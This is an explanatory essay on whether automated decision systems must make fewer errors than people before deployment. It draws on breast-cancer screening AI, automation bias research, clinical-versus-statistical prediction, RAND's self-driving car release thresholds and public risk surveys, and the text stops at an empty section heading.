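# Do automated decision systems need fewer errors than humans to be worth deploying?

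## Errors, baselines and ways of sharing a decision

An automated decision system is software that takes the details of a case and returns a judgement, for example that an X-ray probably shows cancer or that a claimant does not qualify for a benefit. Hospitals, carmakers and government offices use such systems for work that people used to do alone, and did imperfectly. The usual argument for a new system is that it makes fewer mistakes than humans do. People disagree about whether that is reason enough to deploy it, and about what the person who used to decide should do afterwards.

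Britain's National Health Service (NHS) offers women aged 50 to 70 a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years to screen for cancer. Two readers examine each mammogram, and a panel settles their disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared a Google program with the first human reader on past mammograms of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services. The program found 54.1% of the cancers and the reader found 43.7%. Given these figures, a hospital could replace a reader with the program, let it advise the readers, or keep it out until its lead is much larger. How many fewer errors does a machine have to make before a hospital should use it, and in which of these roles?

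### Two kinds of error

A false negative is a missed case, here a cancer that the reader passes as normal. A false positive is a false alarm, here a healthy woman whom the reader calls back for more tests. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a reader finds, and specificity is the share of non-cases that a reader clears. About 17 in every 1,000 women in the study had cancer, so the published rates give the following rounded figures.

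| Per 1,000 women | First human reader | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Cancers missed (false negatives) | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 47 | 56 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 936 | 927 |
| Sensitivity | 43.7% | 54.1% |
| Specificity | 95.2% | 94.3% |

The program misses about two fewer cancers than the reader but raises about nine more false alarms, so it makes more errors in total, roughly 64 against 57. Someone has to decide how many needless recalls are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer. The balance between the two kinds of error depends partly on how the program is set up. It gives each mammogram a score, and its operators choose the threshold above which a score triggers a recall. Kelly and colleagues chose a threshold that favoured sensitivity. Their later analysis suggested that a stricter one could match the readers' specificity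 and still detect a competitive number of cancers.

The column for the human reader is the human baseline, which is the error rate of the people who now do the task, on the same cases and under the same conditions as the machine. This baseline depends on which cancers are counted and whose decisions are measured. Both sensitivities look so poor because Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer that came to light within 39 months of the mammogram, including those that doctors found only at the next screening round, some of which may not have been visible to anyone at the time. On the cancers that the original screening caught, the program's sensitivity was 91.3%. The NHS relies on two readers and a panel, but the program's sensitivity was higher than that of their joint decision as well.

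Conditions also change. The researchers had set the program's threshold using images from about 2016. When they ran it silently alongside the readers at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024, it would at first have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. The researchers had to reset the threshold.

### Who decides, and who can correct whom

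When a person decides alone, only another person can catch a mistake. In British screening, the second reader and the panel check for mistakes, but in many other kinds of work nobody checks.

In decision support, a person makes the decision after seeing a machine's recommendation. The person can reject a recommendation that is wrong, but a correct one can prevent the person's own mistake only if they accept it. Medicine mostly limits machines to this role. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) write in *Stuck on Suggestions* that clinics do not hand over the whole decision because mistakes in healthcare are dangerous and liability for a machine's error is legally unsettled.

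AI support of this general kind has done well in at least one large trial. Jessie Gommers and colleagues in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reported that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI-supported group later had an interval cancer, one that appears between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 in the double-reading group. The trial's abstract on cancer.fr (2026) reports higher sensitivity in the AI-supported group and 98.5% specificity in both groups.

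Deferral is a rule that sends some cases to the machine and others to a person. Only one of them sees each case, so neither can correct the other, and the results depend heavily on the rule. A simple form of deferral is hard to avoid, because Google's program cannot process mammograms of women with breast implants or sets with missing views, and people have to read those. A more ambitious rule would send each type of case to whichever side handles it better. Among women attending for the first time, the program recalled 7.1% and the first reader 11.8%, and the program found at least as many cancers. Among women who had attended before, the program found more cancers but also recalled more women. A service could in principle give the program more of the first-time attenders, though Kelly and colleagues did not test such a rule.

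Under full automation, the machine decides each case and no person reviews it. People can still correct the system as a whole by monitoring its recall rate and moving the threshold, as the researchers did in London. But this doesn't help a woman whom the system has already wrongly cleared, who would wait for symptoms or her next appointment, up to three years away.

Real workplaces combine these ways of sharing a decision. Kelly and colleagues simulated a service in which the program replaced the second reader and the human panel still settled disagreements, so the panel could correct an error by either the program or the remaining reader when they disagreed. Total reading time fell by 32%, although the panel had 60% more reading to do. The mixed team caught 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two readers had caught.

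People often describe such arrangements as having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve, or can override, each machine decision. This is always true of decision support, never true of full automation, and true of deferral only for the cases that reach a person.

### Automation bias and complacency

A right to overrule the machine is useful only if the person uses it at the right moments. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues called it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", in a definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system by someone who assumes it is working. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*,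 clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been reliable so far, they have several tasks on hand, and their shift is nearly over.

An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from a machine, and an error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Linda Skitka, a psychologist who worked with Mosier, produced both in one experiment, which she describes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments never were. Across 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, failed to announce an event 6 times, and was wrong 6 times.

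A student makes an error of omission when a gauge drifts into its red zone, the aid stays silent, and the student does not press the button. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 silent events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same 6. A student makes an error of commission when the aid recommends a response that the gauges contradict and the student makes it anyway. Students with the aid made an average of 3.92 of these errors out of a possible 6, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong directives.

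The aid was still worth having overall, since students with it handled 88.7 events correctly and students without it handled 83.7. By Skitka's averages, the aided group handled about 11 more events correctly where the aid was right and about 6 fewer where it failed. These were students using a simulator for course credit, and both numbers would probably be different for airline pilots. It is harder to dismiss the finding that the students followed the aid's bad directives even though they thought it was only about 81% accurate, well below the 94% that Skitka gives as its true accuracy.

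An error of commission is fairly clear evidence of automation bias, since the person had the advice and acted on it. An error of omission is harder to interpret, because different causes can lead to the same missed button. The student who missed the gauge may have taken the lack of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong, which is bias, or may have stopped looking, which is complacency. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

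### Too much reliance, too little, and what a good team looks like

People over-rely on an automated system when they accept its wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject advice that is correct. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

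Specialists also sometimes over-rely on AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, while seeing an AI's estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice.

These definitions depend only on how the advice turned out, which can be unfair to the person. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* describes people judging whether aircraft would come too close to each other, with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Someone who always followed the aid would over-rely on it in one decision out of ten. But if their own judgement was right only 80% of the time, always following the aid would still be better, unless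 they could tell when it was wrong.

The last two terms describe how a person and a machine perform together. Augmentation means that the person with the machine does better than the person alone. Complementarity is a harder test, because the person with the machine must do better than either of them alone. In the screening table, the reader misses 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women and the program misses 7.9. If the reader missed 8.5 with the program's help, with no increase in false alarms, that would be augmentation, but the program alone would still miss fewer. Complementarity would require them to miss fewer than 7.9 together.

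Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone drew this distinction between "human augmentation" and "human-AI synergy" in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of 106 experiments. On average, they found augmentation but no synergy. Their 2026 paper, *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI. A study that compares only the doctor with the doctor plus program cannot distinguish augmentation from synergy.

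### Where the terms come from

Most of this vocabulary comes from research on cockpits and industrial control rooms. Airlines and regulators had pushed automation because human error contributed to so many accidents, and psychologists then noticed that the new aids led to new errors. Mosier, who was based at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Skitka studied these errors in the 1990s under the name "automation bias". Research on complacency, which looks at people who monitor systems that rarely fail, belongs to the same line of work.

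In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", and traced disuse largely to false alarms. They argued that designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. In the screening table, about 56 of the program's roughly 65 alarms per 1,000 women are false, even though its specificity is 94.3%, because few of the women have cancer. A screening reader who gets used to dismissing these alarms will eventually dismiss a correct one and miss a cancer.

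AI policy writing has since adopted these terms. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. They use the term both for missing a problem and for following bad advice. They list it among risks to human autonomy, so they are concerned with people's capacity to judge for themselves as well as the number of errors. They cite an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's labels. Participants corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. They also cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had fallen by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. If that holds more widely, the human baseline can get worse once an automated system is in use.

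### Three views

Some people think a machine should replace or advise a person as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than the person does. Others want it to make far fewer first. A third group wants a person to check every decision, and can cite the right in European data-protection law not to be subject to automated decision-making. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* examines that right and warns that human checkers often rely too much on the computer. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this over-reliance, known as automation bias, erodes the user's ability to control the system.

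This disagreement is partly about values, such as who should answer for a death, but much of it is about facts. People disagree about whether anyone can fairly compare human and machine error rates, whether a person and a machine together outperform the better of the two alone, and how often people follow wrong advice from machines. They also disagree about whether people watch machines less closely as the machines improve, and whether organizing the work better can prevent this.

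## The view that fewer errors than people is enough

People who would deploy a machine as soon as it beats the humans now doing the job can put their argument in four steps.

1. A harm is equally bad whether a person or a machine causes it.
2. If the machine does not do the job, people will carry on doing it, with the mistakes they make now.
3. Those mistakes go on hurting people for as long as everyone waits for a better machine.
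4. So the machine should take over as soon as it does less harm than the people it would replace.

The argument is about harm, which a count of errors measures only roughly. In the NHS screening study, the program made more errors in total than the first human reader but missed fewer cancers. On those figures, anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than about five times as bad as a needless recall should still prefer the program.

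### The charge of a double standard

In *Robophobia*, the law professor Andrew Keane Woods argues that what matters is whether an algorithm "outperforms current methods", not whether it "has any flaws". He thinks people rarely make this comparison, and instead reject a machine when they see it fail, without asking how often a person doing the same job would fail.

Woods compares this to refusing the measles vaccine. A small portion of children get flu-like symptoms from it, and a parent who thinks only about those symptoms will choose the more dangerous option of leaving the child open to measles. He also cites aviation, where pilots warned that computerized flight controls would bring new dangers. Woods says they were right, since some crews have become complacent and understand their aircraft less well. But flying is far safer than it used to be, so he thinks it would be irresponsible to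 remove the computers.

Much of *Robophobia* describes cases in which people hold machines to a stricter standard than humans. In 2018, Arizona's governor shut down Uber's self-driving tests after one of the test cars killed a pedestrian, but announced no policy change in response to the 1,010 deaths in the state that year from crashes involving human drivers. In one survey, judges assigned more responsibility to a self-driving car than to a human driver for the same conduct, and awarded the victim more in damages. Critics want algorithms' decisions explained, though officials and bankers routinely refuse visas and loans without explanation. Woods also cites experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people lost almost all their faith in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but did not react that way to mistakes by humans.

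Some of Woods's examples are weaker than others. Amazon abandoned a hiring program after it kept recommending men over women for engineering jobs. Woods objects that nobody had shown the program to be worse than the human recruiters, but nobody had shown it to be better either, so by his own test we can't tell whether Amazon made a mistake. He also reports that Teslas had one crash per 3.34 million miles with their semi-autonomous features switched on, compared with one per 492,000 miles for American cars overall. He concedes in a footnote that the best comparison would be with new cars of similar value, for which he had no figures. Together, his examples are good evidence that people often judge machines without comparing them to anything, but weaker evidence that the machines were better.

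Woods accepts that people may prefer a human to a better machine when they bear the consequences themselves, as when a patient picks a warm but less accurate surgeon. He doesn't accept this when other people bear the consequences. For example, a man who insists on driving himself, although a self-driving car would be safer, endangers everyone else on the road.

Woods would sometimes deploy even a machine that is worse than a human, because machines improve much faster than people do. His example is a self-driving car that is 20% worse than human drivers but likely to become many times better once it is in wide use.

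### Seventy years of statistical prediction

The idea that a formula might beat an expert is older than AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting how a patient will behave or fare. Grove and Meehl describe both in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*. Each starts from the same facts about a person, such as test results and life history. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over and may discuss them with colleagues. In the mechanical method, someone puts them into an equation or another fixed procedure, which produces the prediction.

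Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled studies of human health and behaviour that compared the two methods. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in most of the others the two methods were about equally accurate. In a later preface, quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that the clinician's informal method was more accurate in no more than 5% of 136 studies. Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), looked only at mental health practitioners and found a similar but modest advantage for statistical prediction across 67 studies.

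On the view that fewer errors is enough, even a modest 10% lead justifies using the equation. A tie might also favour it, because it costs less to run than a case conference. Woods treats doctors' continued preference for their own intuition, decades after Meehl, as a clear case of bias against machines.

These studies compared ways of combining facts that somebody had already collected. A psychologist who interviews a patient, notices that he is frightened and records it has done a good part of the work before the equation is applied. So the studies support automating the final judgement more strongly than they support automating the whole job.

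### The rule in a newsroom

Simon Robinson, executive editor of the news agency Reuters, told a meeting in Oxford that the company had committed to using an AI tool in producing news only if the tool's average error rate was lower than that of humans doing the same task. Reuters now translates stories with AI because the software makes fewer errors on average than human translators. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2025), who reports this in *Companies want AI to be better than the average human*, says most companies use the same standard, though he cites no survey.

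He also describes how the oil company BP gave a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, the exam that its safety engineers have to pass. The model scored 92%, above the average human candidate. BP's team still wasn't confident enough to deploy it as an adviser to the engineers, because they didn't know why it had got the other 8% wrong, or how often humans would have missed the same questions.

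Someone who holds the view can agree with BP, although this case looks like a counterexample. An exam mark counts a wrong answer about a minor procedure the same as one that leads to an explosion, even though the second is more harmful. BP knew that the model made fewer errors, but not that it would do less harm. Jeremy Kahn makes the same point about medical scans, where a program could beat doctors on average and still miss more of the most aggressive cancers. An average is a safer guide in translation, if most mistakes there are about equally serious and an editor can correct them later.

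### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

The claim that delaying deployment harms people is easiest to quantify for cars. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then the chief US road-safety regulator, pointed out that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before. "If we wait for perfect," he said, "we'll be waiting for a very, very long time."

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organization, tried to estimate how many deaths such a wait would cause. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), they compared three rules for when to let the public use self-driving cars. The loosest rule allows the cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, while the other two require them to be 75% or 90% safer.

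The answer depends on things that nobody knows yet, so Kalra and Groves built a model into which a user can put different guesses. As they explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), the user chooses:

- how much Americans would drive if there were no self-driving cars
- how much safer ordinary cars will become
- how soon and how widely people will switch to self-driving cars, and whether they will then drive more
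- how safe the self-driving cars are at first, and how quickly they improve
- whether owners can upgrade the cars they already have.

The model then calculates each year's road deaths with and without self-driving cars. It doesn't predict which guesses are right. Kalra and Groves ran it on 500 sets of guesses and looked at which release rule saved the most lives in each.

Over 15 years, the 10% rule saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly all of these scenarios. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) puts the 15-year gain at thousands of lives, but it also quotes a passage from the study in which the short-term gain can reach hundreds of thousands. Over the long term (30 years, according to the magazine), the 10% rule saved more lives in every scenario, and by more than half a million in many of them.

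In one example, RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two hypothetical release dates for self-driving cars. In the first scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People trust these cars more and adopt them faster, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

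Kalra and Groves assume that self-driving cars improve faster once they are in use. The software learns largely from driving on different roads and in different weather, and in 2017 developers had only small test fleets to learn from. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a company that makes self-driving vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the study.

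The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents the road-safety offices of American states, made a similar argument in July 2026. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, complained that people had demanded perfection from self-driving cars while tolerating human drivers, whose crashes kill over 36,000 Americans a year. He was responding to research in which Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. On that figure, the cars would easily meet RAND's 10% threshold but fail its 75% one. Adkins was objecting to a demand for perfection, though, and a 75% threshold doesn't require perfection.

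### What if early release teaches nothing, or ends in disaster?

RAND's case for early release would be weaker if being on the road did not help the cars improve, or if one terrible crash turned the public against them. A simplified version of RAND's example shows roughly how much weaker. Suppose that 37,000 Americans would die on the roads every year without self-driving cars, that adoption and safety both rise at a steady rate, and that owners can upgrade their old cars. These assumptions give the following rough totals.

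| What happens | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020, cars 90% safer by 2035 | 780,000 |
| Release in 2020, cars 90% safer only by 2040 | 760,000 |
| Release in 2040, cars already 90% safer | 400,000 |
| Release in 2020, a crash soon ends sales, near-perfect cars return in 2050 | 180,000 |

The totals are lower than RAND's, mainly because Americans drive more over time in RAND's example, but early release saves roughly twice as many lives as waiting in both versions.

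In the second row, the cars reach 90% in 2040 whether or not anyone is using them, so release doesn't speed up learning. This hardly changes the total, because few people own a self-driving car in the early years and its quality then makes little difference. Earlier adoption matters much more. By 2040 these cars already account for 40% of miles, whereas under the strict rule sales are only beginning.

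The assumption about learning matters less than it first seems if near-perfect cars take 20 years either way. If engineers could get there in three years with test fleets alone, waiting would lead to few extra deaths. Kalra and Groves found that early release and waiting led to similar numbers of deaths only under conditions of this kind, which they considered implausible. Waymo's record gives some reason to doubt that judgment. If the comparison is fair, the company made its cars well over 10% safer than human drivers with its own taxi fleet, without selling cars to the public.

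Woods's proposal to release cars that are still worse than human drivers depends more on later improvement. The cars would kill extra people from the first day, and unless they improved, they would never save enough lives to make up for those deaths.

A backlash is the more serious problem. In the last row of the table, early release saves fewer than half as many lives as waiting until 2040. Suppose waiting would remove any risk of a backlash. On these figures, waiting would then be better only if early release had more than about a 63% chance of ending this way, or about 49% if the crash kept self-driving cars off the roads until after 2070. The dates are invented, and nobody knows the real probability. But a shorter wait would cause fewer deaths, so a much smaller risk of backlash could justify it.

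Kalra similarly told RAND that a major backlash could lead to "the greatest loss of life over time", and that the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The study's conclusion, as Canadian Underwriter quotes it, is more cautious than its title implies. It suggests that a middle ground may save the most lives.

Someone who thinks that fewer errors is enough can accept all of this. If a backlash is likely, early release will lead to more deaths, which is a reason to wait even if a death caused by a machine is no worse than any other. The estimate of harm can also include slow learning and rare catastrophic mistakes. Both affect how much harm the machine is likely to do, but the principle is still to choose whatever does the least harm.

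I think this reply works, but it makes the principle much less decisive in practice. A regulator could accept the argument and still ask for cars that are 50% safer, because voters would not forgive anything less. The regulator would then have to plan around the double standard that Woods complains about, however unreasonable it is.

The reply also doesn't cover every objection. Woods himself says that if self-driving cars reduced deaths overall but increased them for one group of people, we might reasonably decide that the unequal distribution cancels out the benefit. A better estimate of total deaths can't settle that objection, because it is about who dies. Someone who agrees with Woods would need the machine's error rate for each group, which an average like the one Reuters uses doesn't provide.

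## The view that the machine must be much better than people

A regulator who fears a public backlash may ask for a wide margin of safety as a tactic. Other people want a wide margin because they think a machine that makes slightly fewer errors than a person can still do more harm. Most of their reasons concern what happens after deployment, when the people around the machine become less careful and it repeats its mistakes.

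### When the overseer stops correcting

*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that, with some exceptions, nobody should use an algorithmic tool for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions unless it is significantly "better than human" at the task.

The argument is that human oversight weakens as a tool improves. A court or hospital may accept a tool that makes mistakes because it expects a professional to correct them. Professionals do check a tool that is obviously poor. As the tool gets better, automation complacency sets in, among experts as well as novices, and its remaining errors go uncorrected. On this account, the most dangerous tools are good but not excellent. A nearly perfect tool makes so few errors that the lack of checking hardly matters.

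Suppose a doctor working alone misses 10% of cases and a program misses 12%. In a trial, alert doctors catch half of the program's misses, so together they miss only 6% and the hospital buys the program. A year later the doctors are paying less attention and catch almost none of its misses, so the rate rises to nearly 12% and patients are worse off than before. If the program had missed only 2%, the same loss of attention would have raised the rate from 1% to about 2%, still far below the doctor's 10%.

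The hospital could avoid this trap more easily by ignoring the promised oversight and asking whether the program alone does better than the doctor. A program that misses 8% passes that test even if nobody checks it. So for tasks that a machine can finish by itself, the argument supports requiring the machine to do better than people without help, but not to do much better. The argument is stronger where a person has to take over when the machine fails. A driver who has been looking out of the window for an hour, and who rarely drives any more, may have only seconds to deal with an emergency. The machine then has to outperform people by enough to make up for the harm from bad handovers as well.

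Zerilli and colleagues are also unclear about how much better the machine must be. Sometimes they ask for considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert makes, and sometimes for near-perfect reliability, which can be a much stricter standard. They are impressed by a program that predicted US Supreme Court rulings correctly 75% of the time, compared with 60% for 83 legal experts, and they think software of this kind is approaching their standard. But a lawyer who stopped checking that program would accept a wrong prediction one time in four.

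Zerilli and colleagues recommend three strategies:

- Wait until the tool is nearly perfect.
- Split the decision into parts, automate only the parts that a machine does almost perfectly, and give a person real work on the rest.
- Use a tool that is plainly mediocre, so that nobody is tempted to defer to it.

They think the most promising approach is to split the decision between software and staff. Their example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about 2 million injury claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. In 2018 it was planning to use software that would accept simple claims, such as one for a cut that needs stitches, and pass everything else to staff. The software could not decline a claim, so its mistakes might cost public money but could not deny an injured person cover.

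Zerilli and colleagues make their main exception to the rule for mediocre tools. A program that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend can draw on far more records than a judge could read, so it may be useful even if it is often wrong. They still urge caution, because these tools improve, and a tired judge may start deferring to one without noticing.

### One program's mistakes repeat

Suppose that a doctor misses 5% of cases of some disease. If a second doctor who also misses 5% sees every patient, and their mistakes are independent, they both miss 0.25% of cases (5% of 5%). A program that misses 4% is better than either doctor alone, but running it twice on the same scan gives the same answer, so it still misses 4%. To match the pair of doctors, it would have to miss one-twentieth as many cases as one doctor.

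The program's mistakes may also all affect the same group of people. The last column of the table shows the results if they all affect patients with an unusual form of the disease, who make up 4% of the total, while the doctors' mistakes are spread evenly.

| Per 1,000 patients with the disease | Missed in total | Missed among the 40 with the unusual form |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 50 | 2 |
| Two independent doctors | 2.5 | 0.1 |
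| Program, asked once | 40 | 40 |
| Program, asked twice | 40 | 40 |

The program does better than a single doctor on average, but it fails every patient in the smaller group. A second opinion from another hospital won't help them if that hospital uses the same program.

Real doctors' misses are not fully independent, since doctors go to similar medical schools and struggle with the same faint tumours. If each doctor misses a share *p* of cases and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). With *p* at 5% and *r* at 0.2, that is 1.2%, nearly five times the share for independent doctors but well below the program's 4%. The pair would do as badly as the program only if *r* reached about 0.79.

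This is a good argument against replacing two doctors with one program, but a weaker one against using the program at all. If their mistakes were independent, a doctor and the program together would miss 5% of 4%, or 0.2%, which is slightly better than two doctors. The mixed team in Kelly and colleagues' simulation also found more cancers than two human readers did. Where one doctor now decides alone, patients have no second opinion to lose. Second opinions also lead to more false alarms if either doctor's alarm is enough to recall a patient. Two independent doctors who each raise false alarms for 5% of healthy people would together recall almost 10% of them.

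People who are less worried about correlated errors point out that engineers can correct a shared fault everywhere at once, whereas a doctor who learns from a missed tumour improves only her own work. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, people who sent in evidence listed learning across a fleet among the things that set driverless cars apart.

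But somebody has to notice the fault first. Researchers in the London screening trial could quickly see that the program recalled far too many women. A missed cancer may not be discovered for years, and if the misses are concentrated in a small group, the overall rate can look normal. Zerilli and colleagues mention a risk assessment system in Washington, D.C. that stayed in use for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court, apparently because people assumed someone had validated it rigorously.

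### Speed and scale

Scale alone doesn't make a program more harmful than human clerks. A clerk who decides 20 valid benefit claims a day and wrongly refuses 5% of them turns away one deserving person a day. A program that decides 20,000 valid claims a day and wrongly refuses 4% turns away 800, but the 1,000 clerks needed to decide the same claims would turn away 1,000.

It does make a bad day more harmful. Suppose a faulty update raises the program's rate of wrongful refusals to 30%. It now wrongly turns away 6,000 people a day, whereas 1,000 clerks are very unlikely to get that much worse overnight. If faulty updates were live for about 14 days a year, the program would lose its advantage over the clerks. A program that normally made wrongful refusals at a rate of only 2% would lose its advantage after about 39 such days. A wider margin therefore allows more time to find the fault, though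 in some fields a fault does a lot of harm very quickly. In high-frequency trading, as Zerilli and colleagues note, a faulty program can make many more trades while its operators are still working out what went wrong.

Scale also concentrates liability for errors. About 36,000 people now die on American roads each year. If one company's cars did half of the country's driving and were twice as safe as people, they would still be involved in roughly 9,000 deaths a year, and the company would be the obvious defendant in the lawsuits. Human drivers would have caused about 18,000 deaths over the same miles, but no single defendant would have faced more than a few of the claims. This liability gives the company a strong reason to want a much wider safety margin. It is a weaker reason for the public to want one, because the cars would already save about 9,000 lives a year.

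### Unfamiliar errors and uncertain figures

Machines also make mistakes that people would not. The Department for Transport expects driverless cars to do some things differently from human drivers, and says this may create new risks where the two share the road. For example, a cyclist who has learned over years to guess what a distracted driver will do next has no such practice with software.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, make a related criticism of the promise that driverless cars will prevent 94% of road deaths. The figure is the share of fatal crashes that investigators blamed on human error. People who make the promise assume that software would have avoided all of those crashes and would cause no new kinds.

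Someone who only counts harm can rightly reply that a strange death is no worse than a familiar one, and that a fair count of crashes will include both. But the count has to run long enough to include the rare ones. Suppose human drivers would have caused 100 fatal crashes over some distance. Cars that are 10% safer would cause about 90, but luck alone can easily move a count of that size by 10 in either direction, so a regulator could not tell them from human drivers. Cars that are 75% safer would cause about 25, and luck would be a very poor explanation for a difference that large. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate that measuring relative safety reliably requires driving well into the billions of miles, too many for test fleets. People could therefore confirm a small safety advantage only after the cars were in wide use.

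Test results can make a car look more or less safe than it is. These errors would tend to balance out if regulators tested machines at random, but companies choose when to apply, and they apply when their results look good. If ten companies had cars exactly as safe as human drivers, about half would get better-than-human results by luck, and a regulator who accepted any lead would let those cars onto the road. Requiring a wide margin screens out most of these lucky results.

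### What the public asks for

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. About half answered questions about human-driven cars and the rest about self-driving cars. Each person read a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and said how easy it would be to accept each one. The researchers then compared the death rates that the same share of each group would accept. They concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

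Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The Koreans wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human-driven ones when the risk was death, 4 times when it was injury, and 3.5 times when it was property damage. Nobody in either country named these multiples or compared the two kinds of car directly, so the respondents were not simply choosing a number that sounded impressive.

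Four times as safe means 75% fewer deaths, and five times means 80% fewer, so these respondents were at least as strict as RAND's middle threshold. But people evidently accept more risk when they need to get to work than they say they will. Half of the Koreans said they would accept about 1 death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, while the real figure was 8.5.

Shariff and colleagues asked 1,745 Americans how much safer than average a driver would have to be before they would accept a ride. Half imagined a self-driving car, and half imagined a human Uber or Lyft driver with a known safety record. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. When the driver was 75% or 90% safer than average, more people would ride with the human than in an equally safe self-driving car.

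The same people also rated their own driving. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them, and people who rated themselves highly tended to demand more of the self-driving car. So perhaps the public wants cars to drive as well as people think they themselves drive, which is better than most of them actually do.

Shariff and colleagues tested this explanation on another 1,925 people and found little support for it. They told half of the participants that most people overrate themselves. This group placed their own driving at about the 61st percentile for safety, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of human drivers, but not significantly less of self-driving cars.

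Distrust may explain more. Liu, Wang and Vincent told Chinese students that either a taxi driver or a self-driving taxi had the average safety record of human drivers. The students trusted the self-driving taxi less, and this accounted for why they were less willing to accept its risks. If people doubt the safety figures for a new machine, it makes some sense for them to ask for better ones.

Other public preferences are harder to defend. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff with two vaccines, one with a 2% chance of not working and one with a 1% chance of not working plus a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Participants chose the first, although its total risk was nearly twice as high. A regulator who always followed preferences like these would leave more people ill.

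In more recent polls, Americans were still reluctant to ride in driverless cars. In August 2025, 78% told YouGov that they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one if cost and convenience were equal. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. These polls don't measure how much safer than human drivers the cars would have to be for people to accept them.

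### A legal bar above the average driver

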